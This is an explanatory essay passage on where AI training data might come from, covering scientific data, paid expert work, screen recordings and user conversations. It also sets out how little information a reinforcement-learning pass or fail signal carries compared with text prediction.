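Scientific instruments produce far more data than people write. In a 2015 forecast that Villalobos and colleagues cite, genomics data alone would reach 2 million to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. They estimate that genomics and astronomy data amount to about 10^18 tokens, a thousand times as much as the text, images and video on the web.

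Much of this is repetition or noise. Two people's genomes are the same at about 999 of every 1,000 letters, so the millionth genome adds little new information. Nobody has shown that training on genomes improves a model's English. Epoch AI was less optimistic about the volume in its 2024 report, judging protein sequences and medical data too scarce to extend the total much. Scientific data is more promising for teaching models science. *AI in 2030* gives the structures of biological molecules as an example of data that is valuable because of its subject, even if it has few tokens.

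### Paying people to make data

Paying people to write a whole training corpus would cost too much. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million full-time writers would produce 70 trillion words a year, without accounting for days off. With 250 working days a year, the total would be 48 trillion.

AI companies spend heavily on smaller amounts of data. willdepue estimates that they pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data, and mentions a rumour that one supplier, Mercor, has revenue of $2 billion and a few million experts under contract. Neither dollar figure comes from published accounts. If the whole $7 billion paid experts $100 an hour to type without pausing at 40 words a minute, they would produce 210 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus, so the companies must be paying for something other than volume.

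Companies spend much of the money on examples of skilled work and on difficult tasks for models to practise. An accountant might write a realistic problem, solve it, and list what a good answer must contain. Companies can also record people using computers, which captures the clicks, corrections and failed attempts that nobody writes down. If these recordings took one screenshot a second, at 22 tokens per screenshot, an office worker would produce about 160 million tokens a year, and a million workers would produce 160 trillion. Most consecutive screenshots would be nearly identical, though, and a screen full of small text probably needs more than 22 tokens.

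Conversations with users are another source. OpenAI's models reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day in early 2024. If users typed a tenth as many, they would produce about 4.6 trillion tokens a year. Unlike web pages, users' replies can also show whether a model's answer worked. But people tell chatbots about their health and their employers' business, so using these conversations raises many of the same privacy problems as using private messages.

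willdepue argues that all this should grow enormously, to over $100 billion a year by 2030, which would mean nearly doubling every year. In this view, current training methods are good enough to automate most knowledge work, and what holds them back is missing data about how people do it. Models are better at programming than at accounting or law because programmers put so much of their work online. The last gaps may also be worth the most, since a system that can do 99% of a job still needs a person, and one that can do all of it doesn't.

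The proposals include surveying what data exists and what is missing, buying companies for their records, persuading firms to stop deleting files, and passing laws covering data from publicly funded research. willdepue suggests running businesses at a loss for the data they generate.

The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that models will keep needing so much data. The same reader's reply raises another option, a model that learns on the job from a company's private data without sending anything back to its developer. If that worked well, developers would have less reason to collect examples of every task in advance. Trask and Strahm, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, also doubt that paid workers and user feedback can provide enough data, describing the gains as incremental, costly and limited in scale compared with what new data sources have made possible in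 the past.

### How much can a model learn from a pass or a fail?

Many of the tasks companies buy are for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that strengthens whatever led to a model's successful attempts. A program checks each attempt, for example by running the model's code or comparing its answer with the correct one. The model writes the attempts, so people need to supply only the problem and a way to check the answer.

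A pass or fail carries at most one bit and, as with a biased coin, less when one outcome is much more likely than the other. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares this with ordinary text prediction, in which the model learns the right answer whether or not it guessed correctly. By Shannon's formulas, the two compare as follows for an answer one token long:

| Chance of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from a pass or fail |
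|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

A model that almost never succeeds therefore learns almost nothing from each attempt. So developers usually start reinforcement learning with a model already trained on text, and try to choose problems it can solve about half the time.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord adds that each attempt can be very long. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens on each mathematics competition problem. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits of information per token, compared with about 3 bits per token late in ordinary training. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens, which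 lowers the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token.

The figure of 3 bits probably overstates the gap, because most of the surprise in text is noise that no model could learn to predict, such as Bob's favourite colour in Dwarkesh's example. Ord checks the figure against GPT-4's size, assuming about a trillion parameters, 30 bits in each, and 10 trillion training tokens. But small models store only about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 would have kept at most 0.2 to 0.4 bits per token. Reinforcement learning would still provide thousands of times less information per token, and hundreds of thousands of times less on the longest tasks.

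Ord expects this to make models narrower. Predicting text taught them about Ming dynasty politics and fashion whether or not anyone planned it, while reinforcement learning mostly improves the skills developers choose to train. Giving credit for partial success could supply more than one bit of information per attempt, though Ord doubts a model could use more than a few bits.

Some bits are much more useful than others. A web page may contain the solution to a problem, but it rarely includes the false starts or how the author noticed them. It also doesn't show how a model with its own odd mixture of strengths should approach the problem. The model can learn from a pass or fail result whether its own approach worked. Useful skills may not take many bits, either. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that English syntax takes only about 700.

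Dwarkesh counters that a model receives these bits only if it already succeeds fairly often, so reinforcement learning may mostly strengthen abilities the model got from text. An important exception is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that in 2016 found a move expert players had not expected. It learned partly by playing against itself, and an equal opponent keeps the chance of winning near one half, where each result gives the most information. Accounting and law have no such automatic opponent, so developers must keep finding problems of the right difficulty as their models improve.

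The computing power needed for models to attempt problems may be a tighter limit than the supply of problems. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared OpenAI's reasoning models and found that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning improved a model's scores as much as letting it reason 100 times longer.
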